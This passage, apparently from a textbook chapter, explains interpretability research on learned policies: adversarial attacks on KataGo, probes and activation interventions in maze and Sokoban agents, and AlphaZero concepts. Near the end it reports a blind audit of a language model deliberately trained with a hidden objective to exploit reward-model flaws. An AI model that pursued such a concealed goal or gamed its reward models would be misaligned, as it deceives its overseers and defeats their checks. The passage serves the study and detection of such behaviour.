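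KataGo has continued to train since these tests, so its current networks may be harder to trap. A match in July 2026 shows how strong it is in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). He had studied it for months, but said he still couldn't be confident of beating it consistently with that head start. The researcher who used the ring strategy beat an older version of KataGo after giving it a nine-stone head start.

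### Probing a network and changing what it computes

Testing shows which action the agent takes in each situation tried. Interpretability researchers try to explain how the network produces its actions, hoping the explanation will also hold in untested situations.

Researchers often start with a probe. As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers $h$, called activations. A linear probe computes $w \cdot h + b$ and outputs "yes" if the result is positive. The researcher chooses a concept, such as "there is an obstacle ahead", and fits $w$ and $b$ to examples with known answers. If the probe is right on new examples, the activations contain information about the concept.

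A policy may not use the information that a probe can read from its activations. Suppose one layer of a robot's network has two activations. $h_1$ is 1 if there is an obstacle ahead and 0 otherwise, and $h_2$ is 1 if the light is on and 0 otherwise. The robot brakes if $2h_1 - 1$ is positive. A probe can read the state of the light perfectly from $h_2$, but the light has no effect on braking. A researcher can test this by intervening on the activations. Changing $h_2$ from 0 to 1 while $h_1$ stays the same doesn't change the robot's action, but changing $h_1$ from 0 to 1 makes it brake.

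An intervention can still mislead if two things always occur together. If the light was on in exactly the test rooms with an obstacle, a probe for the light might rely on $h_1$. Changing $h_1$ would then alter the braking, and the researcher might conclude that the robot brakes for lights. Testing the robot in a room with the light on and no obstacle would show whether it does.

In 2023, Alex Turner, Peli Grietzer, Ulisse Mini and colleagues intervened on one of the maze agents from the goal misgeneralization experiments. During training, the cheese had always been in or near the top right corner. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The team members wrote down forecasts during the project and published a list of questions so that others could make their own forecasts before seeing the results. These forecasts make it harder to claim afterwards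 that the findings were obvious.

The researchers found 11 channels, each a grid of activations laid out like the maze, that tracked the position of the cheese. When they raised a single activation elsewhere in one of these grids, the agent often went to the matching place in the maze, as if the cheese had moved. They also ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and took the difference between the two sets of activations. When they subtracted this difference from the network's activations while the agent was moving, the agent largely ignored the cheese.

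The researchers could only partly control the agent. Some places were much harder to send it to than others, and the information about the cheese was spread over several channels. They also found that the agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the straight-line distance to it was short, even after allowing for route length. A designer who knew only the reward would not have expected this, since walls make straight-line distance a poor guide in a maze.

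### Plans in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them. One bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. Thomas Bush, Stephen Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network (one with a memory) that had learned to play by ordinary reinforcement learning, without being given a planning algorithm or a model of the game.

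The researchers looked for two concepts on every square of the board: the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, if at all, and the direction in which a box will next be pushed off it. Linear probes predicted both much better from the network's activations than from the picture of the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares form a map of the agent's upcoming moves. Early in a puzzle the map was often incomplete or wrong, but it improved as the network ran for more steps.

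To test whether the agent relied on this map, the researchers built puzzles with a short route and a long one. When they altered the activations in the directions found by the probes so that the map showed the long route, the agent usually took that route. The map also appeared at about the point in training when the agent began to solve more puzzles if given extra time before its first move.

Mohammad Taufeeque, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and colleagues have studied a similar Sokoban network in more detail. In 2024 they found that it sometimes walks in circles before a difficult stretch, which gives it more steps of computation. In 2025 they described how it builds paths. Certain channels represent moves in certain directions, and the weights between them extend a path square by square, both forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Where two paths compete, the network keeps the one with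 the stronger activations. They call this description partial, even though the network has only about 1.3 million weights.

### Do explanations predict new behaviour?

An explanation can sound convincing and still be wrong, so it should be used to predict something its author hasn't yet seen. Wu had suggested that KataGo's ring weakness came from its convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods and might therefore fail to recognise a large ring. If so, a different type of network should not have the weakness. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a vision transformer. It lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker, and the original attacker, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5%. Wu's explanation was therefore at best incomplete, and the researchers now suspect that self-play is responsible.

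Wu's account of the gift attack has more support. In that attack, KataGo lets its opponent capture two stones and can't recapture because of the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier position. Wu changed the input that specifies which version of the rule applies, and the network's predictions stayed the same. The network therefore seems to ignore the rule in these positions, probably because the rule almost never matters. The consequences of the mistake also appear within two or three moves, so a deeper search should correct it. The gift attack does weaken faster than the ring attacks as KataGo searches more.

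Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's internal activations in a ring position with those in a position that differed by a single stone and had no complete ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26 a few channels differed sharply. Training against the attack changed the same channels in a similar way. This is a good clue, though the comparison alone doesn't show that the channels cause the blunder. If they do, altering them should make KataGo defend its ring, even against variants of the attack it has not encountered.

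The Sokoban network could originally handle only boards of 10 by 10 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues used their explanation of the network to modify it so that it could play on larger boards. The modified network solved some hard puzzles unlike any it had been trained on.

People can sometimes learn to anticipate a policy from concepts extracted from it. Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by self-play, and kept those that helped another network choose AlphaZero's moves. Four chess grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts, together with AlphaZero's moves, and then found its moves in new positions more often than before. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

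Bear Häon and colleagues (2025) found directions in the activations of two robot control models that corresponded to ideas such as "fast" and "up". Changing them altered the robots' movements in the expected way, in simulation and on a real arm. These models had learned mainly by imitating recorded movements, so the result may not hold for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

In March 2025, Anthropic published a blind test in which one group of researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective, which was to exploit known flaws in the reward models that scored it. Four other teams, who weren't told the objective, had a few days to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This shows that inspection can reveal something that conversation alone misses. But the successful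 teams also searched the training data, and a developer checking a real model doesn't know whether there is a problem to find.

Critics of interpretability point out that most explanations are partial. The 11 channels in the maze network don't account for everything the agent does, and a probe finds only concepts that somebody thought to look for, so a probe for cheese would not have revealed an attraction to the corner. These objections are strong when researchers want to show that a policy has no dangerous behaviour, since the unexplained part may contain some. They matter less for a particular question, such as whether an agent will still go to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. A researcher can answer that without understanding every channel, and can check the answer by moving the cheese.

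Simple forecasts that ignore the network's internals pose a harder challenge. Brown and Young gave each object a single score, and these scores correctly predicted the choice in almost 90% of new pairs. To be worth the extra work, an explanation based on activations would have to be more accurate than that, or succeed where past choices are no guide. Few studies make this comparison. KataGo's ring positions would be a demanding test, because years of ordinary games gave no hint of what the program would do there.
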